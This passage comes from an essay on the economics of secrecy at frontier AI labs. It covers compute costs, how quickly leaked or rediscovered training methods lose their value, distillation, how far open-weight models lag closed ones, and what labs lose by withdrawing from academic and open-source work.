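The evidence from published work is also mixed. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, reviewed 6,517 papers on large, general-purpose models and surveyed 229 of their first authors. Papers that used more compute tended to be cited more, but the team found no strong link between compute and whether the authors worked at a university or a company.

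How much a lab loses by excluding these people depends partly on whether clever thinking can replace large experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra compute, while well above one, they can largely make up for a lack of it. The estimate is 2.58 when compute is measured as raw processing power, which makes the two good substitutes, but −0.10, effectively zero, when it is measured as the number of experiments a company can run near the size of the best current models.

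An outsider with four GPUs can add very little to a frontier lab's work if progress depends on large experiments. But if it depends on raw processing power, a good outside idea could spare the lab many experiments, and the lab would lose more by keeping its work secret. Barnett's list suggests that this varies by topic. FlashAttention, a faster way to run the transformer's attention mechanism, took the equivalent of fewer than three H100s, so a lab that hides such work shuts out many people who could have helped. Far fewer outsiders could check how a data mixture affects a very large model.

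### What a leaked result saves a rival

The DeepSeek figures suggested that final training runs are a small part of what AI companies spend on research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that share for three companies. They relied on press reports for OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D), and on disclosures by two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their R&D spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

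Denain and Wu estimated the cost of most final training runs by dividing the number of arithmetic operations by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent. They assumed that a chip with a theoretical speed of 989 trillion operations a second achieves 15 to 35% of that speed in pretraining and less in reinforcement learning, and that it rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25% and $2, for example, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values. They then compared each company's spending with the models it released about three months later, because a company pays for research before the model comes out.

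| | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs | Other R&D compute for each $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The rest went on experiments of various sizes, AI-generated training data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

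The percentages are less precise than they look. Press reports put OpenAI's research compute at $1 billion, with the cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion and added $3 billion for training, for a total of $5 billion. For GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At the same range of rents, that gives a cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. At MiniMax, one video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the estimated cost of final runs, and leaving out the Hailuo models cuts the company's share to about 12%. The shares also measure money, and experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending because they waste more chip time on failed jobs and waiting than final runs do. Still, even the highest figure for GPT-4.5 is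 less than a quarter of OpenAI's $5 billion.

These estimates give a rough idea of what a rival could save. OpenAI spent about $0.5 billion of its $5 billion on final runs and about $4.5 billion on everything else. If a rival wanted similar models and leaked results spared it half of the other work, it would spend $0.5 billion on final runs and $2.25 billion on the rest. Its total of $2.75 billion would be 45% less than OpenAI's.

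A saving of that size would require an unusually serious leak, because one insight spares a rival only the experiments behind it. Some of the $4.5 billion was also spent on things the rival would still have to buy, such as the computing time to generate its own training data. The $2.25 billion is what the rival saves, and OpenAI suffers only to the extent that the rival uses that money to catch up sooner or take OpenAI's customers.

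If followers regularly saved money in this way, they would spend less on other research for each dollar of final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, since OpenAI would have to skip more than 60% of its other research to reach the same ratio. MiniMax may also have saved money through distillation, as Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with the Claude models. Z.ai is also a follower, but its ratio is fairly close to OpenAI's, possibly because it needs research of its own to maintain its absorptive capacity. As Denain and Wu acknowledge, data from three companies with wide margins of error can't establish whether followers regularly save money this way.

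AI companies' spending on compute has grown since 2024. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that the company's compute for all purposes, including serving customers, cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, by Epoch AI's estimate. If experiments still take a large share of this spending, their results are worth far more to a rival than they were two years ago. By contrast, a rival agency that stole Clifford Cocks's encryption method might have saved years of work but very little money.

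### Ideas that work better at scale

The need for compute also affects who can discover an idea. Some techniques help small and large models equally, while others are scale-dependent improvements, whose advantage over the older method grows with the compute used. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer with its predecessor, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time. They trained small models of both kinds and calculated how many times more compute the LSTM needed to match the transformer's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

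| Scale of training | Extra compute the LSTM needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Very small models (about 10<sup>15</sup> operations for the transformer) | 7.9 times | Experiment |
| Somewhat larger models | 29 times | Experiment |
| Notable models of 2017 | About 77 times | Extrapolation |
| Notable models of 2023 (about 10<sup>22</sup> operations) | 352 times | Extrapolation |

The last figure is for an early form of the transformer, without later refinements, so the table slightly understates how fast the advantage grows.

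The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because the two models improve at different rates. Some loss is unavoidable, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and the rest falls roughly as a power of the compute, C. If the avoidable loss is aC<sup>−α</sup> for the LSTM and bC<sup>−β</sup> for the transformer, and β is larger than α, then the ratio of the compute the LSTM needs to the compute the transformer needs for the same loss is proportional to C<sup>1−α/β</sup>, where C is the LSTM's compute. If α were three-quarters of β, an invented figure, a 10,000-fold increase in the LSTM's compute would make this advantage ten times larger.

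The transformer refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as newer ways of marking word order, gave about the same modest gain at every size. The other large scale-dependent improvement was a better division of compute between model size and data, which gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 levels. All the gains together come to a factor of about 3,360. Because gains multiply, the team compared their logarithms, and by that measure the two scale-dependent improvements account for 88% of the total.

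The evidence for the largest gains is thin. Epoch AI objected that the team experimented on tiny models and extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. It also thinks that better training data, which the experiments did not test, explains much of the progress. The total is sensitive to small changes in method. Gundlach and colleagues put it at 6,930 in the version they presented at a 2026 conference, about twice the later figure. But the share from scale-dependent improvements hardly changed between the versions, and it stayed above half when the team varied the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction.

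Small groups may miss ideas that help mainly in large models. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with several known techniques. The techniques that help at any scale cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Those that help mainly in large models made the smallest models worse, and only matched the older methods as the models grew. A student who tested one of these on four GPUs would have good reason to abandon it. A lab that keeps such an idea secret loses little outside help, because few outsiders could have confirmed that it works, let alone improved it.

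The transformer is an exception, because its advantage was already obvious on eight GPUs. Sanderson and colleagues calculated from the original results that it matched the best earlier system for translating English into French with about one-twentieth of the compute. So an idea can be much more useful in large models and still be easy to spot in small ones.

Rivals with a lot of compute will also find it easier to see the value of a scale-dependent idea. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the example of a world where nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built transformer would then easily beat an LSTM, perhaps by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, so a lab would not need especially skilled researchers to see its value. Somebody would still have to think of the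 idea and decide to test it.

A secret that depends on computing power is least safe from the large competitors its holder most wants to exclude, because it becomes easier for them to rediscover each time they buy more chips. It is safest from universities, which could do little with it. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret partly because few outsiders were looking for it. Few organisations can run very large AI experiments, but all of them are looking for the kind of improvement being kept secret.

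It is unclear how far this applies to post-training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers probably works better at scale, because a small model may rarely solve a problem, which leaves few correct answers to reward. But nobody has measured the gain at different scales the way Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

### How much of a lead comes from secret methods?

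The exclusion benefit depends on how much a company's private methods contribute to its models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated this from 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and separated four influences on it: training compute, progress that all developers share, the company that built the model, and anything peculiar to that model. Their equation is:

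ln(y / (1 − y)) = β<sub>0</sub> + β log<sub>10</sub>(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score as a fraction, corrected for guessing, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of that score. The training compute is c, δ depends on the release period, ν depends on the company, and ε is whatever remains. The team estimated β at 0.79, so ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

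The best model at the start of the period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best at the end was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues estimate that training compute rose about 5,000-fold between them, or 3.7 powers of ten. At 0.79 per tenfold increase, that adds about 2.9 to the log-odds. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two companies only 0.3, while factors specific to the models subtracted 1.3. Overall, they attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of frontier models to compute.

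Company methods account for 14 to 18% of the differences among the 809 models, compute accounts for about a third, and nearly half is peculiar to individual models. Private methods are especially useful for making small models with little compute, where some developers need up to 61 times less than others for the same score. But models from a single company can differ more than 40-fold in efficiency, so knowing the company's secrets does not guarantee an efficient model.

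Based on these results, a lab at the frontier stays ahead mainly by having more compute, which cannot leak. A secret method may be worth more to a company that competes by selling small, cheap models.

However, the regression cannot separate compute from the ideas that make compute useful. Google published the transformer in 2017, and almost every developer in the sample could use it, so the transformer's growing advantage at scale appears in the results as an effect of compute. If Google had kept it secret, much of that advantage would have appeared as an effect of Google's private methods. The figure for company methods may be low partly because many of the best ideas were public, so a future insight of similar importance could be worth much more to a lab that kept it secret.

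The data also end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which have since become standard at the frontier. The main results come from one benchmark, although results on a difficult mathematics test were similar, with a somewhat larger role for company methods. The team had to use outside estimates of compute for closed models.

The estimate for GPT-4.5 looks too high. It implies about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, but Epoch AI's upper values of 100,000 H100s and 165 days would allow only about 1.4 × 10<sup>27</sup>, even if every chip ran at its full theoretical speed. If the true number is a tenth of what Mertens and colleagues assumed, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to about 2.1. Compute would still contribute the most, and the team found the same general pattern when it left out the models with these outside estimates.

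### Compute compared with plutonium

Compute limits who can use a stolen training method, much as plutonium limited who could use a stolen bomb design. A frontier lab therefore mainly has to worry about the fairly small number of organisations that can get enough chips.

More groups can get computing power than could get plutonium, because anyone with enough money can rent chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half. A company with spare capacity could test a leaked method almost at once, whereas the Soviet Union needed years to use the stolen bomb design.

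A stolen training method can also let a thief do more with the compute they already have. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result helps the thief as much as doubling their number of chips. The stolen bomb design, by contrast, did not increase the Soviet supply of plutonium.

At Los Alamos, scarce material sometimes limited discovery as well as production. For example, an outsider without reactor-made plutonium could not have found the flaw in the gun design. AI researchers face the same obstacle whenever an idea needs a test in a large model. But much of the work on Barnett's list needed only a few chips, and for that work the comparison with plutonium understates how useful outsiders are.

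Frontier labs also depend on outsiders for scarce computing power. The American government owned the plants at Oak Ridge, but Anthropic rents much of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that these suppliers may learn about its business and compute needs and use that knowledge against it. The company now plans to lease data centres more directly, partly to reduce this dependence, and has agreed to pay about $125 billion in rent over five years. It would need most of that capacity even if it had no secrets, and other firms will still run the data centres.

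## How long does an AI research secret keep its value?

An AI research secret stops being valuable once the few rivals with enough chips to use it catch up or no longer need it, which can happen in four ways:

- Staff move or talk. In November 2023, people familiar with OpenAI told reporters about a secret project called Q*.
- A product reveals it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and anyone could see that it did far better at mathematics.
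- Others rediscover it. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.
- A better method replaces it. DeepSeek's V3 model matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, but o1-preview had already moved the frontier on. Whatever private methods had made GPT-4o good were by then worth much less.

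### From Q* to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's reasoning models are the best-documented case. Reuters reported in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) that several researchers had written to the company's board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The press learned the project's name and that it involved mathematics, but not how OpenAI had trained the system.

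| Date | Event | Time from o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Reuters reports on Q* | About 10 months before |
| July 2024 | Reuters reports that the project is now called Strawberry | 2 months before |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | – |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek shows a preview of its own reasoning model | 69 days after |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 | 84 days after |
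| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, with its weights and a paper on the method | 130 days after |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek releases an improved R1 | 258 days after |

How long DeepSeek took to catch up with OpenAI depends on the benchmarks used. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat the full o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own comparison. On the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, open-weight models did not close the gap until the improved version of R1 came out in May, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

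DeepSeek's published method is fairly simple. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program scores each one. Training then makes the reasoning behind better-than-average answers more likely and the rest less likely. An answer with score r gets a weight of (r − m)/s, where m and s are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores. If two answers out of eight are right and score 1, while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. DeepSeek had described this weighting rule in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so it already had an important part of the method when OpenAI showed how well reasoning models could work.

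In the ten months before its September 2024 release, OpenAI could develop the technique while most rivals put their effort elsewhere, but it earned no customer revenue from the work. After the release, it could sell the result, but rivals knew what to aim for. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has shown that something is possible, others put serious effort into repeating it.

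Secrecy explains at most part of the fourteen months between the Q* reports and R1. OpenAI needed much of the first ten months to turn an early result into a product, and rivals who read about that result in 2023 would also have needed time to develop it. The idea was also partly public. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI had published work on rewarding individual reasoning steps, and that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on giving models more computation when they answer.

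In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders (2026) say they had heard that OpenAI also wrongly assumed other companies already knew about training models to reason in this way.

Labs now have less time to keep a finished model to themselves. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 218 days after it finished training the model. Buck and Anders doubt that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for that long, because its lead over competitors has shrunk. They add that delays could lengthen again if one company gets far enough ahead to stop worrying about the others.

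### When researchers change employer

AI researchers often move between labs, and the law does little to slow them down in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The state has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872, and since 2024 this has applied even to agreements signed in other states. California courts also won't block former employees from taking a new job on the grounds that they couldn't do it without using their old employer's secrets.

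Under trade secret law, an employer can still sue someone who takes confidential files or uses confidential information, but only if it took reasonable steps to keep that information secret. A lab therefore has to spend something on protection (P) just to keep its right to sue.

Copied files are much easier to trace than what departing employees remember. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material before leaving for OpenAI. Within days a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The next month xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had hired xAI's staff to obtain secrets. In February 2026 the judge dismissed that complaint because xAI had not alleged enough wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, as opposed to the people it had hired, but allowed xAI to amend it.

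Even a successful trade-secret case can take longer than the secret stays valuable. American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in March 2024 with stealing files about the company's AI computing systems, and a jury convicted him in January 2026, 22 months later. Such cases may deter theft, but they are unlikely to restore a lead that lasts a few months. A quick court order can help if the employer discovers the copying in time.

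Employers in Britain have more power to stop staff from leaving for a competitor. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some departing staff there to paid non-competes of up to a year. After a year, much of what a researcher knows about current methods will be out of date. But the lab pays a full salary for no work, and ambitious researchers may prefer an employer that lets them leave freely.

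Staff can also pass on secrets without changing jobs. Buck and Anders say that friends at one AI company often have good gossip about another, and that some researchers have told them things that sounded like important leaks. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling law before Google DeepMind published it, though it is unclear whether they heard about it or worked it out themselves.

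The best-paying labs probably gain a good deal of knowledge when researchers change jobs, as well as losing some. Epoch AI notes that researchers also move from poorer labs to richer ones, and that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can benefit from a secret without learning it. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's outputs. The new model picks up some of the older one's abilities, even though the outputs need not reveal how the older model was trained.

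The accusation became prominent with R1. In January 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, though Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. In Scientific American's later article *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the machine learning researcher Lewis Tunstall said he could not be completely sure that DeepSeek used no OpenAI outputs. But he said other labs' attempts to repeat the work suggested that its method would succeed without them.

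By 2026 the alleged distillation was on a much larger scale. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude. Developers have distilled R1's reasoning into other models with only about 4 billion tokens.

The results of distilling R1 depend heavily on the size of the new model. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs solved 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9%. Epoch AI cautions that distilled models may do well on particular tests and worse in general use. It guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, which is too little to make up for having a tenth of a leading lab's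 compute. A follower probably also needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task.

A lab can prevent much of this by keeping its best model private or selling it only to selected customers. But the sales it gives up to protect its lead are also a cost of secrecy.

### An estimate from a well-informed outsider

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and drafted the post with Anders, tried to estimate how much people inside AI companies know that he does not. He imagined choosing between a job at a frontier lab, with its access to private information, and a crystal ball showing everything he would otherwise learn over the next n months. His median guess was that the two would be equally useful at n = 2.5. AI company staff he asked gave a similar median answer.

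This figure is one informed person's guess about information that would help him make AI safer. He thinks new algorithms and model designs have been the least important part of what insiders know for that purpose. A competitor would care much more about them, so the figure may be too low for commercially valuable methods. He also hears a lot of gossip, and a rival with fewer contacts would be further behind, but a rival lab can learn from its own experiments.

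The figure is also an average over many kinds of information. Early knowledge that reasoning models worked would have been worth far more than 2.5 months of foresight, while most lab secrets are probably worth less.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A more systematic approach is to compare open-weight models with closed ones. Researchers score many models on the same tests and find the first closed model that did as well as the best open-weight one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general capability index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

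Cybersecurity has had more attention, because defenders want to know how soon attackers will have similar tools. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks on company networks. The open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the longer attacks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that the later GLM-5.3 scores 160 on a cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

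| Source | Skills tested | Date or models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
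| Mantell and Stewart | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The figures depend partly on when the researchers start counting. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day every day after that. Epoch AI seems to have counted back from October for GLM-5.3, but the model was already available in August, so its lag at release was probably shorter than six months. Epoch AI also warns that some of its cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests.

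A rival's release date can be misleading too. Fast Company Middle East described GLM-5 as an "Opus-like" model that appeared within a week of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. But GLM-5 scored about 9 points lower on Epoch AI's general index, roughly level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the previous June. A week would also have been far too short to copy Opus and train a model of that size.

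It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models took eight and a half months to catch up with the first reasoning model, but about five to six months to catch up with the first strong models for agents, which carry out long tasks such as programming. They see catch-up times halving with each new type of model, but they base this on three periods and on their own choice of models and tests. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose slightly between its two general measurements.

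None of these lags measures secrecy alone. Followers usually have much less compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Even if a follower learned a closed model's methods on the day of release, it might need three months to train a model with them. Distillation shortens the measured lag, because it can bring a follower's scores close to the leader's while its methods remain far behind.

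Suppose a lab uses a new method privately for six months and then releases a model. A rival works out the method a month later and spends three months training its own version. The measured lag between the two models is four months, but the secret lasted seven. If the rival instead distils the released model and matches its scores in two months without working out the method, the measured lag is two months and the method is still secret.

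The lags also leave out other closed labs, which are often the most important competitors. They have more compute than most open-weight developers and may catch up much sooner. The most useful figure for a lab keeping a secret would be the time until the first serious competitor could use the method, but nobody outside the labs has measured that.

### Two labs find weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI's announcement on 5 December 2026 is direct evidence about rediscovery. Researchers testing unreleased models at both companies had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" in the mathematics behind some widely used cryptography. They reported the weaknesses to the American government and withheld the methods.

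This suggests that a finding made with a frontier model may not stay exclusive for long. Two labs with similarly capable models are likely to give them similar problems, and each can try many approaches quickly. GCHQ had public-key cryptography to itself for years, partly because few people elsewhere were working on the problem. But each of these labs had a close competitor searching in the same field.

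But this case can't show how long either lab was the only one to know what it had found. The companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, and they are withholding the exact dates, so the discoveries may have been days or months apart. There is also a selection effect, because the public hears about a coincidence like this one but may never hear about something only one lab has found.

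One lab may still have influenced the other, even though they worked separately. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Those attacks did not threaten any system in use, but they showed every other lab that searching for weaknesses with an AI model could succeed. The December announcement gives the same encouragement to anyone with a good enough model, even if they don't know the methods.

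Both companies want to keep these weaknesses from attackers until people have moved to newer cryptography. Unlike with a training method, keeping them from rivals does not help either company sell its models. The companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but others may take much longer, so this kind of secret may need protection well after it has stopped being exclusive.

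### What a few months are worth

Keeping a training method secret brings less exclusion benefit (E) when competitors catch up sooner. If they catch up in four months instead of twelve, the secret-holder gets a third of the benefit, assuming each month is worth the same.

In a fast-moving field, however, each month may be worth more. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the most recent period, compared with every 213 days in the early period of large language models. Four months was once little more than half the gap between releases and is now more than twice the gap. More money is also at stake. They also report that Anthropic's annual revenue rate has grown by more than $65 billion since May 2025, which amounts to about $5.4 billion in additional revenue a month. A secret that accounted for 1% of that increase would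 bring in $54 million a month before costs.

The invented lab in the earlier ledger lost $10 million overall when a rival found its method after four months. If each of those months had been worth $20 million instead of $10 million, the lab would have gained $30 million overall.

The lab could also save on protection, because it would have to guard the secret for only a few months. If that halved the initial cost to $15 million, the original secret would make a profit of $5 million, even at $10 million a month. In practice the saving may be smaller, because a frontier lab nearly always has another secret to protect and can't dismiss its guards or relax its computer security whenever one expires.

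A lab can let its researchers talk about an old method once competitors have it. The lab would then be more attractive to people who want to publish, and would give up very little of its lead. But it is hard to know when competitors have the method. If OpenAI could wrongly believe that its rivals already knew about reasoning models, another lab could just as easily keep guarding a method that its rivals have been using for months.

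## What do AI companies lose by withdrawing from universities and open software?

A company can stop publishing and still use what others publish. Its staff can read public papers and run public code, and if the company has enough in-house expertise, they will understand most of what they find. OpenAI, for example, built its GPT models on the transformer, which Google had published.

A secretive lab mainly loses the contributions outsiders would have made if they had known more about its work, such as improvements to its methods and fixes to its software. It may also lose researchers who want to publish. How much these losses matter depends partly on whether outsiders still produce ideas that a frontier lab can use.

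### Useful ideas from outside the labs

Universities still produced 68.1% of AI papers in 2024, compared with 11.5% from companies, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. But companies built 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities built one. The number of papers is a poor measure of their value to a frontier lab, so looking at particular techniques helps.

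In 2022, Tri Dao and colleagues published FlashAttention, a way of computing attention that made training GPT-2 about three times as fast as with one widely used program. The attention step in a transformer compares every token with every other, so each of the model's many attention calculations produces about 67 million scores for a text of 8,192 tokens. At two bytes each, the scores take up 134 megabytes, but an Nvidia A100 GPU has only about 20 megabytes of its fastest memory. Earlier software wrote the scores to slower memory and read them back. FlashAttention splits the calculation into blocks that fit in the fast memory and keeps running totals to combine them into the same answer.

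PagedAttention, which Woosuk Kwon, Zhuohan Li and colleagues published in 2023, saves memory when a trained model answers users. The model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed, which take about 800 kilobytes per token in a 13-billion-parameter model. Earlier software often reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for the longest possible text. If the limit was 2,048 tokens and the conversation ended after 300, about 85% of the space was wasted. PagedAttention assigns memory in small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, so a conversation wastes at most 15 tokens' worth. The team's open-source program, vLLM, could serve two to four times as many requests as earlier systems on the same hardware.

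Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, simplifies learning from people's preferences. The usual method trains a second model to predict which answers people like, then uses it to score the main model's answers. DPO skips the second model and minimises this quantity for each pair of answers:

loss = −ln σ(β(Δ<sub>w</sub> − Δ<sub>l</sub>))

Here Δ<sub>w</sub> is how much the logarithm of the preferred answer's probability has risen since this stage of training began, and Δ<sub>l</sub> is the same for the rejected answer. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. With β at 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer ten times more likely and the rejected one ten times less likely, the loss falls to 0.49.

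Keller Jordan developed Muon in late 2024, during an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Muon is an optimiser, a rule for turning the model's errors into changes to its weights. It evens out each set of changes so that a few large ones do not dominate the rest. Jordan and several collaborators described it in a blog post.

| Technique | Where it began | Hardware in early tests | Later use |
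|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Stanford and the University at Buffalo | 8 A100s | PyTorch, a widely used AI library, includes it |
| PagedAttention | Mainly the University of California, Berkeley | Up to 8 A100s | Companies serve models with vLLM |
| DPO | Stanford | 4 A100s for a 2.8-billion-parameter model | Meta used it to train Llama 3 |
| Muon | An open contest | 8 H100s | Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, using a modified version |

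These four examples are successes, but most academic papers change nothing at a frontier lab. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also say little about which outside techniques they use. Still, eight GPUs were enough to develop methods that large companies later adopted.

A lab that publishes nothing still gets all four for free. It loses out when its own methods differ from the public ones. Dao's team at Stanford could write FlashAttention, which speeds up attention, only because Google had explained how attention worked. If Google had kept the transformer secret, it would have had to find the same trick itself. A lab that now replaces attention with a private design faces that problem, because outside engineers will keep improving the public version. A lab loses much less by keeping a data mixture secret, since its model can still run on standard software.

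Outsiders also tend to study models whose weights they can access. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Turing Post that open models would be the "engine for the next ten years of AI research", because they allow a kind of exploration that companies can't really support. If he is right, much of the free research will fit Chinese open-weight models best, and closed labs will have to adapt it to their own.

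Companies also produce public ideas. Bostrom notes that a firm can profit from giving away an idea if it owns something the idea makes more valuable, as a mining company with a new extraction technique can profit from its own deposits even if other miners copy the technique. Nvidia benefits similarly because faster public software makes its chips more useful. Its engineers helped write the third version of FlashAttention, along with engineers from Meta and other companies. A closed lab can therefore expect some useful public work to continue even if other frontier labs stop publishing.

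### The price of private software

PyTorch began at Meta. OpenAI adopted it as its standard tool in 2020, saying that it cut the time needed to try new ideas for generative models from weeks to days. Meta handed PyTorch to an independent foundation in 2022. A lab that changes PyTorch can offer its changes to the public project or keep them in a private copy, known as a fork.

The lab can still copy public improvements into its fork, but its engineers have to adapt them. If they rewrite the code that divides a model among chips, and the public project later reorganises the same files, the engineers must combine the two versions and test the result. They may have to do this again after every public release. If they stop, the fork gradually becomes incompatible with other tools.

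DeepSeek explained in April 2025 that its software for serving models had started as a copy of vLLM more than a year earlier, and that it had changed the copy so heavily that other people would find it hard to use. It also had too few staff to maintain a public version, so it decided to contribute individual features to existing open projects instead. DeepSeek had not been trying to keep the code secret, but a secretive lab's copy would diverge from the public version in the same way.

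Outsiders also find mistakes in public code. When a batch of training text is too large for a GPU's memory, software processes it in pieces and combines the results. In October 2024 Daniel and Michael Han, who run a small company called Unsloth, publicised an error in how several popular programs did this. The programs averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those averages, which gives short pieces too much weight. If one piece has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1, the correct average is 1.1, but the programs would have used 1.5. Maintainers of the public code soon corrected it. A lab with its own modified copy of the code could copy the correction, but only its own staff could find a similar mistake in code it had kept secret.

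OpenAI has benefited from sharing a tool of its own. Philippe Tillet created Triton, a language for writing fast GPU programs, as a student at Harvard. OpenAI hired him and released a new version in 2021. PyTorch's compiler now uses Triton, so many recruits will have used it before they arrive. Engineers at the chip company AMD also adapted Triton to their own chips. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy AMD chips on a very large scale, and it will need software that runs well on them.

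Contributing code can reveal secrets, though. In March 2025 Alibaba's engineers added support for the Qwen3 models to a public library several weeks before the company released them, and the code revealed part of the models' design. Alibaba planned to publish the models anyway, but a closed lab would have to remove such clues before contributing code. A lab can avoid much of the loss from withdrawing from open software by sharing general tools and withholding code that reveals a particular method, unless its security rules ban outside software altogether.

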